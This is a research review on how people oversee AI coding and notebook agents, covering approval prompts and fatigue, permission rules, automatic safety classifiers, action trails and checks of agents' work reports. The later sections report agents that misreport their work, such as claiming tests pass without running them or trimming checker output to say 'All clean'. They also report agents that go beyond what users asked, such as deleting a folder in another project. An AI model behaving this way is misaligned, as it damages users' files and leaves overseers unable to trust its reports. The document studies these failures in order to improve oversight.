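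Warning users that an AI makes mistakes doesn't reliably help them catch those mistakes. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes a study in which marketing and sales professionals read explanations of AI-written analyses of marketing data. They were told repeatedly that the AI often made mistakes and were asked to look for some, but they still often missed serious flaws, many of which took no technical knowledge to recognize. Pausing more often for confirmation may make this worse if people start approving without looking.

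Checks can also take far longer than the seconds in these examples. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) observed ten scientists using Anthropic's Claude Science on their own tissue images. All ten said they wouldn't trust a result they couldn't see in an image or plot, even with an explanation and the code. Four opened their data in a separate image viewer to check it, and one of them got a working view only 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. About half of the recorded inspections, though, were brief glances.

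Under the formula, there should be fewer checks when each one takes that long, but it would be better to make them quicker. An owner who has written down that the lamp should cost 110 can compare one number in a couple of seconds, so it makes sense to check even before quite short cells.

Redoing a step can also take longer in a notebook than the formula predicts. The formula counts only the wrong step and those after it, assuming that the agent can return to the state just before the error. After correcting the price cell, for example, the agent has to reload the table before rerunning the cell, or the prices go up twice. If loading takes ten minutes, a price cell that runs in a second takes ten minutes to redo. A schedule based on the cell's own running time would leave too long between checks.

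The formula also weights waiting and checking time equally, but an owner who can do other work while the agent runs might count a minute of waiting as a quarter of a minute of checking. The slow cell would then have to take about 32 units of time, not 8.1, to justify the middle check.

Some errors waste hardly any time. A cell that uploads the new prices to the lamp shop's website might take five seconds to redo, so under the formula the agent would have little reason to stop before running it. But customers may have bought lamps at the wrong price by the time the owner finds the mistake, and running the cell again won't change what they paid. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model includes only time. They suggest that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

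## How people respond to approval prompts

Most coding agents ask for permission before an action such as uploading new prices to a shop's website. This request, called an approval prompt, shows the user one action and waits for them to allow or refuse it. The user has to predict what the action will do, whereas at a confirmation point they look at finished work.

### What a click authorizes

At launch, the agent in Databricks notebooks asked before running code. The user could allow one run, every run in the current conversation, or every run until they changed the setting. Posit's *Permissions & Trust* similarly lets users of the company's assistant choose whether to allow one action, a session or a project. VS Code's *Explore Agentic Development* explains how to allow only one exact command in the current session, but the editor also has a setting that approves everything.

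Most prompts give the user little to judge by. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the usual prompt in current products shows a raw command on a single line. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains, as Zhong, Liao and colleagues point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of public reports of file damage and leaks.

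A notebook prompt can show the whole cell, which tells the user more than the name of a script. But Python code in a cell can delete a folder, send a table to a website or start another program. Unless something outside the notebook limits the kernel, general permission to run cells lets the agent do almost anything the user could do on that computer.

Even an approval prompt for a single cell doesn't show the values in the kernel, so a second request to run the lamp shop's price cell looks the same as the first.

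Broad permissions are common among people who use agents for general programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for the command-line version of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In June 2026, 5% of active users had a rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43% had a rule that allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. A rule for Python is an even more obvious shortcut in a notebook, where nearly everything the agent does is in Python.

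### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic published those figures in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users. Auto mode replaces most prompts with an automatic check. To compare the check with human review, the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

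Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, a language model that judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier let through, so adding these testers' decisions to the classifier's would have raised the total stopped only slightly, to 943, or 89.6%.

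Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, the decline in attention as approval prompts accumulate. Fatigue can't fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, though, because they approved about 83% of them even early on. Some testers had probably learned to click through prompts long before the study. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the others, for example by working faster.

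Anthropic designed this comparison and sells the product that did better in it. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and someone with a company database open might read more carefully. Using clearly dangerous commands also favors a classifier built to catch them. Still, the testers were paid and knew they were being evaluated, and most of them approved a command they should have rejected after a quick reading.

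In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, and a careful reader would approve them too, so the high rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because people may reject a plan just to improve it. But a plan describes the work in ordinary language while the user can still change its direction. A user who would approve a cell containing `dropna()`, the pandas command that removes rows with missing values, without thinking about it might well object to a plan to "remove products without a price".

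Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and the share of sessions flagged may differ between the two modes.

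### Which prompts people read

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August, then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default (respondents could choose several answers). The 48% figure is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The two groups were different people, and someone can read a command without recognizing the danger, but people probably also overestimate how carefully they read.

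About 77% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. These habits would help with a cell that deletes a file, but would do little about one that removes half the products from a table in memory, because the owner expects the agent to clean data.

A third of respondents had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading requests defeated the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another had stopped caring once the requests all looked similar. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a preference. A system that learned from the second interviewee's clicks might treat a command as trusted when the interviewee was only tired of being asked.

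Refusing an action can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee refused several requests while debugging, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Suppose the lamp shop's owner wants to keep every product, and so refuses a cell containing `prices.dropna(subset=["amount"])`, which removes products without a price. The agent could then write `prices[prices["amount"].notna()]`, which produces the same table, because the refusal covered only one line of code. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

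### Careful with code, careless with actions

The survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, published in November 2026, compared how carefully the same people check an agent's code and its actions. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% said they did this, a difference too small to show that careful code reviewers treat actions differently.

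The survey covered seven types of action. Approval without close review was least common for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files (21% of developers often gave it) and most common for requests to access the internet or connected tools (36%). Developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, approved several risky types of action without close review less often. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, unlike a command whose effects haven't happened yet.

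Developers who knew about the risks were more likely to approve actions without close review. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts.

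Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they didn't use more safeguards. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they granted, while differences between activities explained 2.1%. Even so, 53% gave agents high autonomy for testing, compared with 34% for planning.

Developers also said when an agent should check in with them, with 65% choosing changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code and 57% choosing ambiguous instructions. A standard approval prompt can handle the first case. When instructions are ambiguous, the agent needs to ask what the user meant, and a request to run a command doesn't do that.

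Although 83% of participants said agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding were understanding code they hadn't written, keeping track of changes, and not knowing whether the output was right. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This was more common among people who found approval requests and other interruptions demanding, though the link was weak.

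Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66% included a request for reliability, and 59% included at least one of three other requests: to see what the agent does and why (35%), to limit what it can do (34%), and to reverse its mistakes (19%). One developer wanted the agent to be "bounded, observable and reversible". More prompts would meet only some of these requests. A prompt lets people stop an action but not undo one, and people who click without reading learn little about what the agent is doing.

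The survey relies on people's descriptions of their own behavior. Approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it can also be sensible. The researchers didn't ask which actions respondents had approved in advance through their settings. They discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions, many because respondents had finished suspiciously fast, so the quality of the final sample depends on how well that screening worked. The main results held when the researchers analyzed their two recruitment channels separately.

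### Rules that settle the question in advance

People who tire of answering prompts could write rules beforehand for the software to apply. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel, with no code or notebook involved. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

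One group approved or refused every action. A second group had a model approve some actions and pass on the rest. The third group wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people who answered every prompt blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions, those who had the model's help blocked 53.9%, and those who wrote rules blocked only about 40%. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and they then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. All three groups felt similarly in control.

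It isn't clear why the rule writers approved requests so often. People who had chosen "never" for private data didn't see requests for it, so those who did see them may already have been more permissive. Not every approval was a mistake, either. In the group that saw every prompt, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have welcomed the help.

Rules might work better if they were narrower. Li, Khabra and colleagues (*Options, Not Clicks*, 2026) built ConLeash, a system that attaches a boundary to each permission. The boundary covers where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the action does to it. If an agent asks to search a file, for example, the user can allow searches in that file or anywhere in its folder. Later searches inside the boundary go ahead without another prompt, but a search of the whole home directory triggers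 a new one.

In a small study by the researchers who built ConLeash, a system that offers narrower permissions, 16 people tried both it and ordinary prompts. Before the study, only three of them said they read prompts carefully, and 13 had used "always allow" just to make prompts go away. They chose a lasting permission in 13.3% of decisions with ordinary prompts and 46.3% with ConLeash. With ConLeash, 41.9% of the agent's actions then went ahead without a new prompt. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash. The study shows that people will use narrower permissions when software offers them, but it doesn't show whether they choose the right ones.

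Folders work well for limiting an agent's access to files, but tables in a kernel aren't organized into folders. Even if the lamp shop's owner limited the agent to the shop's price files, the agent could still raise the lamp's price twice. A comparable limit for a notebook would let the agent create new tables but not change `prices`.

### What an automatic check looks for

With auto mode, Anthropic took most of these decisions away from both the user and the user's rules. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead at once, as do actions that match a narrow rule from the user. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later with version control, which stores earlier versions of files. Everything else, including shell commands and outside tools, goes to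 the classifier. Broad rules such as "allow all Python" don't apply in auto mode, since they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier.

The classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block each action, leaning toward blocking. It reasons at length only about the actions that fail this check. If it still blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

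The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier to approve something, and removes the results of earlier actions because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, an early version wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

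Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then. The safety company Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic examples, and changes to the classifier cut its miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. Other companies have also moved toward automatic approval. Databricks' *Genie Code* says that an AI classifier now approves its notebook agent's actions by default, though users can choose to approve each one themselves. Snowflake's *Permission modes* lists an automatic mode, still in preview, for an agent that also works in notebooks.

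Such a check is far less useful for catching a bad analysis. Suppose the agent is about to drop every product without a price, and the missing prices all belong to the supplier whose file uses decimal commas. Anthropic's classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Removing rows from a table in memory is none of these, because the owner can load the file again. The classifier also doesn't receive the output that shows which supplier the missing prices belong to.

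Even with that output, it couldn't tell whether dropping the rows suits the analysis without knowing what the owner wants to find out. Dropping them is reasonable if the owner only needs a list of products that are ready to sell, but misleading if the owner wants the average price across both suppliers. An instruction to "clean the data" doesn't specify which the owner wants.

Li and colleagues found a related gap when they replayed 50 real programming sessions through auto mode. By their definition, the agents had crossed the boundaries of earlier permissions 291 times, and auto mode stopped six of these crossings. In one case, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another. ConLeash flagged 278 crossings, but the test favored it because the researchers labeled the sessions using the same kind of boundary that ConLeash enforces. Many of the crossings may also have been harmless.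 The comparison mainly shows that checking for dangerous commands catches different actions than checking whether the user agreed to them.

### Asking about consequences

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tried to improve the approval prompt itself. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then several steps later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks harmless, so the user has to connect the request with the earlier copying to see the problem.

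The researchers gave each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of approval prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, six of them harmful. The most detailed prompt repeated the user's original restriction, showed the exact file and recipient, and included a statement that the file came from raw invoice rows. It did not indicate that the action broke the restriction.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
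|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing the same facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but the difference from the plain log was small enough to be due to chance. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either version. Notebooks often contain such chains, because one table feeds another.

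Better questions take longer to answer, so an agent can't ask them about everything. At the median times in the table, 20 prompts about consequences would take 11 minutes to answer and 100 short prompts would take 27, although in practice people get through that many short prompts much faster because they don't read them.

### Fewer prompts or all of them

A prompt for every action protects people who read the prompts. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves each action by hand, and it still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to production systems. Frequent prompts also slow the agent down and can help the owner remember which cells have run. In Yan's study, the people who saw all 18 prompts blocked the most, and those who saw only 10 were no more careful. But 18 prompts in a few minutes are too few to tire anyone, and the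 difference between the two groups was small.

The argument for fewer prompts is that few people keep reading them when nearly every request is harmless. In Anthropic's experiment, each tester met one dangerous command among what could be dozens of routine prompts, and people refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Refusal rates were higher in two experiments where bad requests were more common. Hossain and colleagues made half of the requests harmful, and people refused 45% of those with the shortest prompts tested. In Yan's experiment, more than a third of the actions were excessive, and participants who saw every prompt refused about 60% of them. The tasks and wording also differed, so rarity may not be the main reason for the lower rate in Anthropic's experiment. That explanation would fit the general pattern, though, and it suggests that people may pay more attention if most of the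 prompts they see deserve it.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concluded from a simulation that removing prompts helps only if the right ones remain. In the simulation, each prompt made careless approval of the next more likely. The best policy depended on the assumed rate of fatigue, so the simulation can't determine how many prompts to keep. One simulated attack never triggered a prompt because it split a large payment into amounts small enough for the rules to allow.

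Fewer prompts with more useful questions seem better for most notebook owners. A prompt before every cell mostly trains people to click, and an automatic check is probably better at catching a destructive command. The agent should still ask before anything that reaches beyond the notebook, such as uploading prices, and before choices that change what the analysis means. For the missing prices, a better prompt than "Run this cell?" would be "This removes 1,800 of 4,000 products, all from the second supplier. Remove them, or read their prices as decimal commas?"

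An agent that assumes the missing prices are ordinary gaps won't ask that question. The software around it can catch some of these cases without understanding the analysis, for example by counting a table's rows before and after each cell runs and pausing when many disappear. The row count wouldn't change if the agent raised every price twice, so the owner would need a different check to catch that.

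## Showing the user what the agent did

When an agent acts without asking, the user has to find out afterwards what it did. An action trail, a record of the agent's actions in order, is meant to help. Most agents already provide one as a column of text beside the work, as Datalore's side panel did. It is hard to make a trail both short enough to read and detailed enough to reveal a mistake.

### What a trail can contain

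Take the repair in which an agent corrects a typo in the second line of the lamp shop's price cell and runs the cell again, raising the prices a second time. A trail could describe this repair in several ways:

| Content | Entry for this repair | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Ran the price cell | That the prices had already gone up once |
| Reason | "Running the cell to test the correction" | What else the run would do |
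| Changed cell | Old and new versions of the second line | What happened in the kernel |
| Values before and after | Lamp: 110 before, 121 after | Why the price changed |
| Summary | "Fixed the typo. The cell now runs." | The second price rise |

The user can see the damage only by comparing the values before and after, which the software can capture without understanding the code. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that compares the project folder before and after each command. In a notebook, the comparison would also have to cover the variables in the kernel. *HiLSVA* (2026), a system for scientific visualization, records the planned steps, the executed actions and the state of the software, which could help a user notice that the agent skipped a step.

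But recording everything would soon produce more than anyone could read. A table of 4,000 products has 4,000 prices, so the trail would have to show only a few products, or summaries such as the number of rows and the average price. The average would show that prices had risen by 10% a second time, but not that two products' prices had been swapped.

A summary, by contrast, leaves out most of what the agent did. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analyzed, the agent typically took 59 actions and made four claims in its final message. They gave a language model only that message and asked it to reconstruct what kinds of actions the agent had taken and how many of each. The model scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. An owner doesn't need to know about all 59 actions, but someone has to choose which ones matter. If the agent chooses and hasn't detected that the prices went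 up twice, it will leave that out of the summary.

### Three studies of a browser agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of how to better present an agent's trail, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that works mainly in a web browser, not in notebooks. Its trail includes a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

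In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They had the agent put a pizza in an online cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and calculate what a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Many found the trail wordy and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point. They also missed errors. Of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task, 10 gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed this but still didn't get the right answer. In the pizza task, the agent told one participant that it had added three items to the cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart held only two.

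The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Only two participants noticed this assumption. A notebook agent makes the same kind of unannounced choice when it uses a supplier's tax-inclusive price because the file has no column called `amount`.

For the second study, the researchers prepared three shorter presentations by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's main actions, another was a paragraph with links to screenshots, and the third, called a specification, listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They always had access to the full trail as well.

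Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the specification. They took nearly nine minutes per answer with the specification and about six and a half with the other two. Participants used each design on a different set of three tasks, so some of these differences may come from the tasks.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, which helps explain the flowchart's poor result. A flowchart can show that an agent went to the aquarium's website, found the prices and compared the totals, without showing that it made up one of the prices. Participants ranked the full trail best for checking an answer, although they liked using it least.

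The third study, with 12 new participants, tested an interface that kept the full trail and added the specification. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a question mark if that was unclear, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trail. Half the answers were wrong, and people had about five minutes for each.

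| Measure | Ordinary trail | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time per answer, overall | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 |
| Time when people recognized a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g measures a difference in units of standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

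Participants who recognized a wrong answer did so about 40 seconds sooner with the new interface, but they didn't catch more wrong answers. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly only because participants wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trail and none with the new interface.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trail, people who accepted an answer were less sure of it when it was wrong (3.6) than when it was right (5.0). With the new interface, they were about equally sure in both cases (4.8 and 4.7), so their doubts no longer gave them a reason to recheck the answer.

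These results are uncertain because they come from few judgments. The plausible range for the 40-second saving includes no saving. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves to check the answer. That may have made the two interfaces' accuracy more similar, and few people would check everyday tasks this thoroughly.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. The researchers had filled in the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's own account, so a requirement still received a tick when the agent wrongly reported meeting it. A model filling in the checklist from the same account could easily repeat the mistake.

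In a notebook, the list of assumptions looks more promising than the ticks. The notebook's owner can judge "used the price including tax" in a few seconds, and might never have thought to ask about it. A tick beside "prices raised by 10%" could mislead the owner unless the software has compared the old and new prices.

### Starting from a result the user chose

A trail of the agent's work can begin before the agent acts, with the user's question about an output. *Point, Revise, Review* presents marimo-lens, a September 2026 extension to the marimo notebook. The user marks a point or an area in an output, such as a peak in a chart, and types a question about it.

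Lens finds the cell that produced the output and works backwards through the cells it depends on, nearest first. It keeps at most 64 cells and 24,000 characters of code, and reports anything it leaves out. The agent receives this code and a picture of the output showing the user's mark, but can still read, change and run other cells.

As the agent works, Lens shows which cell it is working on. The agent can bring a finished chart or table into view. Once the agent has dealt with the question, Lens saves the question, the mark and the cell, sometimes with a short summary. The user can reopen the request later, which puts the mark and the question back on the current version of the output.

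The paper follows an analyst exploring open data from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. The analyst has learned that nearly all the drawings from 1925 to 1945 belong to the Index of American Design, a New Deal project to document American objects. A timeline of the drawings peaks at 4,375 works in 1936. The analyst marks the peak and asks whether a few prolific creators account for it. The agent receives the marked timeline and the code behind it, then counts the works by each creator. It finds that a few creators don't explain the peak, since the most prolific made only 1.9% of the works and it takes 79 to account for half. The agent also returns a gallery of sample works from that year. The analyst notices that works by different people look alike and asks what connects them.

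The analyst never has to describe the peak in words or search a long log for the answer. If the agent had misunderstood the mark, the analyst could have reopened the request and moved the mark. But an old mark may point to something else if the chart has since changed. A saved request also shows only that the agent has responded, and its answer may still be wrong.

The paper demonstrates Lens on one analysis in one notebook. No user study has tested it, so its effects on accuracy, speed and understanding are unknown.

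The design seems to have a gap in cases like the lamp notebook. marimo links cells by the names they define, and the cell that raises the prices defines none. If the owner marked the lamp's price of 121, Lens would probably trace it to the cell that loads the table and miss the one that raises the prices. The agent might still find that cell by reading further, but the context Lens gathered wouldn't lead it there.

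### Diagrams, timelines and trees

*Demonstration of BobFlow* (Bai, Huang and Li, 2026) replaces notebook cells with a diagram. Each box is an operation, such as loading a file or joining two tables, and the arrows show where the data goes next. The user can open a box to see its code and results. The diagram grows as the agent works, so the user doesn't have to match a separate column of text to the analysis. The software saves a version after every action.

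In one example, an analyst asks for the average film rating in each genre. The agent joins a table of films to a table of ratings, then adds a box that removes records without a rating. The analyst sees that about 20% of the joined records have no rating, and follows the arrows to the box that drops them. She would rather count missing ratings as zero, so she selects the step that added the box and tells the agent to do that. The agent starts a new branch from that step, and the averages fall by 0.6.

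Replacing a missing rating with zero is a doubtful choice, since a missing rating doesn't mean that viewers hated the film. The diagram and the statistics for the joined table helped the analyst find a decision that she would otherwise have missed, but the diagram couldn't show her which option was better. A box labelled "clean ratings" could easily look harmless, much as the flowchart made the browser agent's process look reasonable.

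The diagram seems to help the agent too. On 104 data science tasks, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 79.1% right with BobFlow and 68.3% with ordinary scripts. Each task also cost about 13% less with BobFlow. Bai and colleagues present no user study, so it is unclear whether people catch more mistakes with diagrams than with cells.

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested their display on people, though with general agents rather than notebook agents. AgentGUI shows an agent's run as a feed that separates reasoning from actions, a timeline of how long each part took, a list of commands and their output, and a detailed technical log. Eight participants answered questions about finished runs, using AgentGUI for one run and the agent's standard dashboard for another. With AgentGUI they took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the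 dashboard. One very low score with the dashboard accounts for part of the difference in accuracy. Participants also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

Participants answered factual questions, such as which files the agent had produced, and they knew from the quiz where to look. The study therefore shows that people look things up faster with a clearer display, but not whether they notice an error that nobody has asked them about.

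A trail can also include what the agent decided not to do. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a research agent's run as a tree, with branches for the options the agent pursued, postponed and ruled out. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two long runs on topics they had chosen, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer. They rated how well they could understand the agent's decisions at a median of 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 with the chat window. Thirteen also reported a lower workload with Atlas.

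The ordinary log contained the same rejected and postponed options, but people had trouble finding them among everything else. With the tree, eight participants treated these options as ideas for what to try next. A tree for the lamp notebook could show that the agent had considered the pre-tax price and rejected it, which the finished code doesn't show. But the figures from Suh and colleagues are participants' own ratings, and the browser study suggests that people can feel better informed without catching more errors.

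### The log and the agent's account

Most trails of an agent's work combine a log, which the software writes as the agent works, with an account written by the model. The log can record that a notebook cell ran, when it ran, what it printed and whether it failed. The account includes the model's plan, its reasons and its final summary. Both often appear in the same panel and in the same style, although only the log is a direct record of the agent's actions.

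An agent's account of its work can include steps it never took. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, the agent finished with "All tests pass," but the log showed that it had read and searched the test files and never run them. In another, the agent reported sending its changes to a shared repository, but the log contained no command that would have sent them.

They also found that the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. Comparing the report with the plan is therefore a poor way to check what the agent did, because the two may agree even if the agent did something else.

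In the same study, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich couldn't establish how often such claims are wrong. They had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, and one of them then checked a sample of 99 by hand. The model had accepted 66 of these, but the researcher accepted only 36, so they drew no conclusion from the model's judgments. This disagreement is also a reason to be cautious about using one model to approve another's report.

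*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports (37%) sampled from the same collection of coding sessions. One researcher compared each report with the record of the work, and another verified the result.

The researchers also examined 339 claims from cases in which the agent admitted a problem after the user objected. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, though it had often done real work. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done," but had uploaded its changes to the wrong place. Another ran a code checker, kept only the line of output that gave the number of files checked, and reported "All clean." That line can also appear when the checker has found errors. Resolving such a problem took an average of 4.3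 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 coding sessions and found that 22.6% of the problems developers objected to involved an inaccurate report by the agent. These problems became less common over time, but a growing share involved inaccurate reports. The decline may be because agents improved, but the study could count only problems that someone noticed and complained about.

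Other tests are more reassuring. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent setups small programming jobs that each contained a shortcut that looked like a finished solution. Most setups never reported a job as done after taking the shortcut. In *AgentSWE* (2026), the record contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or only partial success. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an owner with little time should first check the reports that claim the work is complete.

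None of these studies measured reports in notebooks, where an error can leave fewer traces. If a notebook agent writes "The price cell now runs", the statement is accurate. The log will support it and show both runs of the cell, but it won't show that 121 is the wrong price. Similarly, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record agents' work, notes that a log can show that an agent looked something up without showing which passage supported its conclusion.

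### Linking claims to evidence

A tool can use both kinds of record by linking each claim in the account to the part of the log that supports it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that lets a reviewer start with a conclusion and trace it back to the table or chart behind it, the action that produced that table or chart, and any check that followed. Software captures the original records, and a second model infers the links. The tool keeps the records separate from the links, so a reviewer who doubts a link can open the original record. The paper demonstrates the tool on two sessions, one of them an analysis of air-quality data.

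A reviewer still has to decide which claims to follow up. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether another AI could make that choice. The method uses fixed rules to arrange the record into a graph. For a working session, the graph groups each request with the agent's actions and responses, and each item keeps a reference to its place in the original record. A model then reads the graph and picks out decisions that the user should check.

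In one test, eight models each reviewed 100 real coding sessions that stopped just before the user objected to something. The models had to name the decision that most needed checking and cite evidence for it. With the plain record, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of the sessions. Every model improved with the graph, which raised the range to 37% to 61%, but even the best ones still cited nothing correct in about four sessions out of ten.

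The models did worse on longer records. On the plain record, the average for three of the models fell from 67% in the shortest third of the sessions to 42% in the longest. An owner is most likely to want this kind of help after a long session, when it works least well.

Sun and colleagues also changed the behavior of software projects in ways the existing tests didn't catch, similar to silent defects in a notebook. The graph helped all eight models find the altered code. For five research tasks, the researchers added the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one task, Codex detected that data reserved for checking a model had been included in the training data, which inflated the model's score. Without the method, Codex hadn't reported the problem. The researchers chose these five tasks as illustrations, so the results don't show how often the method would succeed. The experiments also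 tested only AI reviewers and didn't measure whether people make better decisions with their help.

Yang and colleagues built a detector that checks an agent's report against the record before the user relies on it. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims that the researchers had marked, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, caught 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. But the detector checks only what the report claims, so it would miss an agent that drops all the products from one supplier and doesn't mention it. The method that Sun and colleagues tested could catch this, because it looks for important decisions whether or not the agent reported them.

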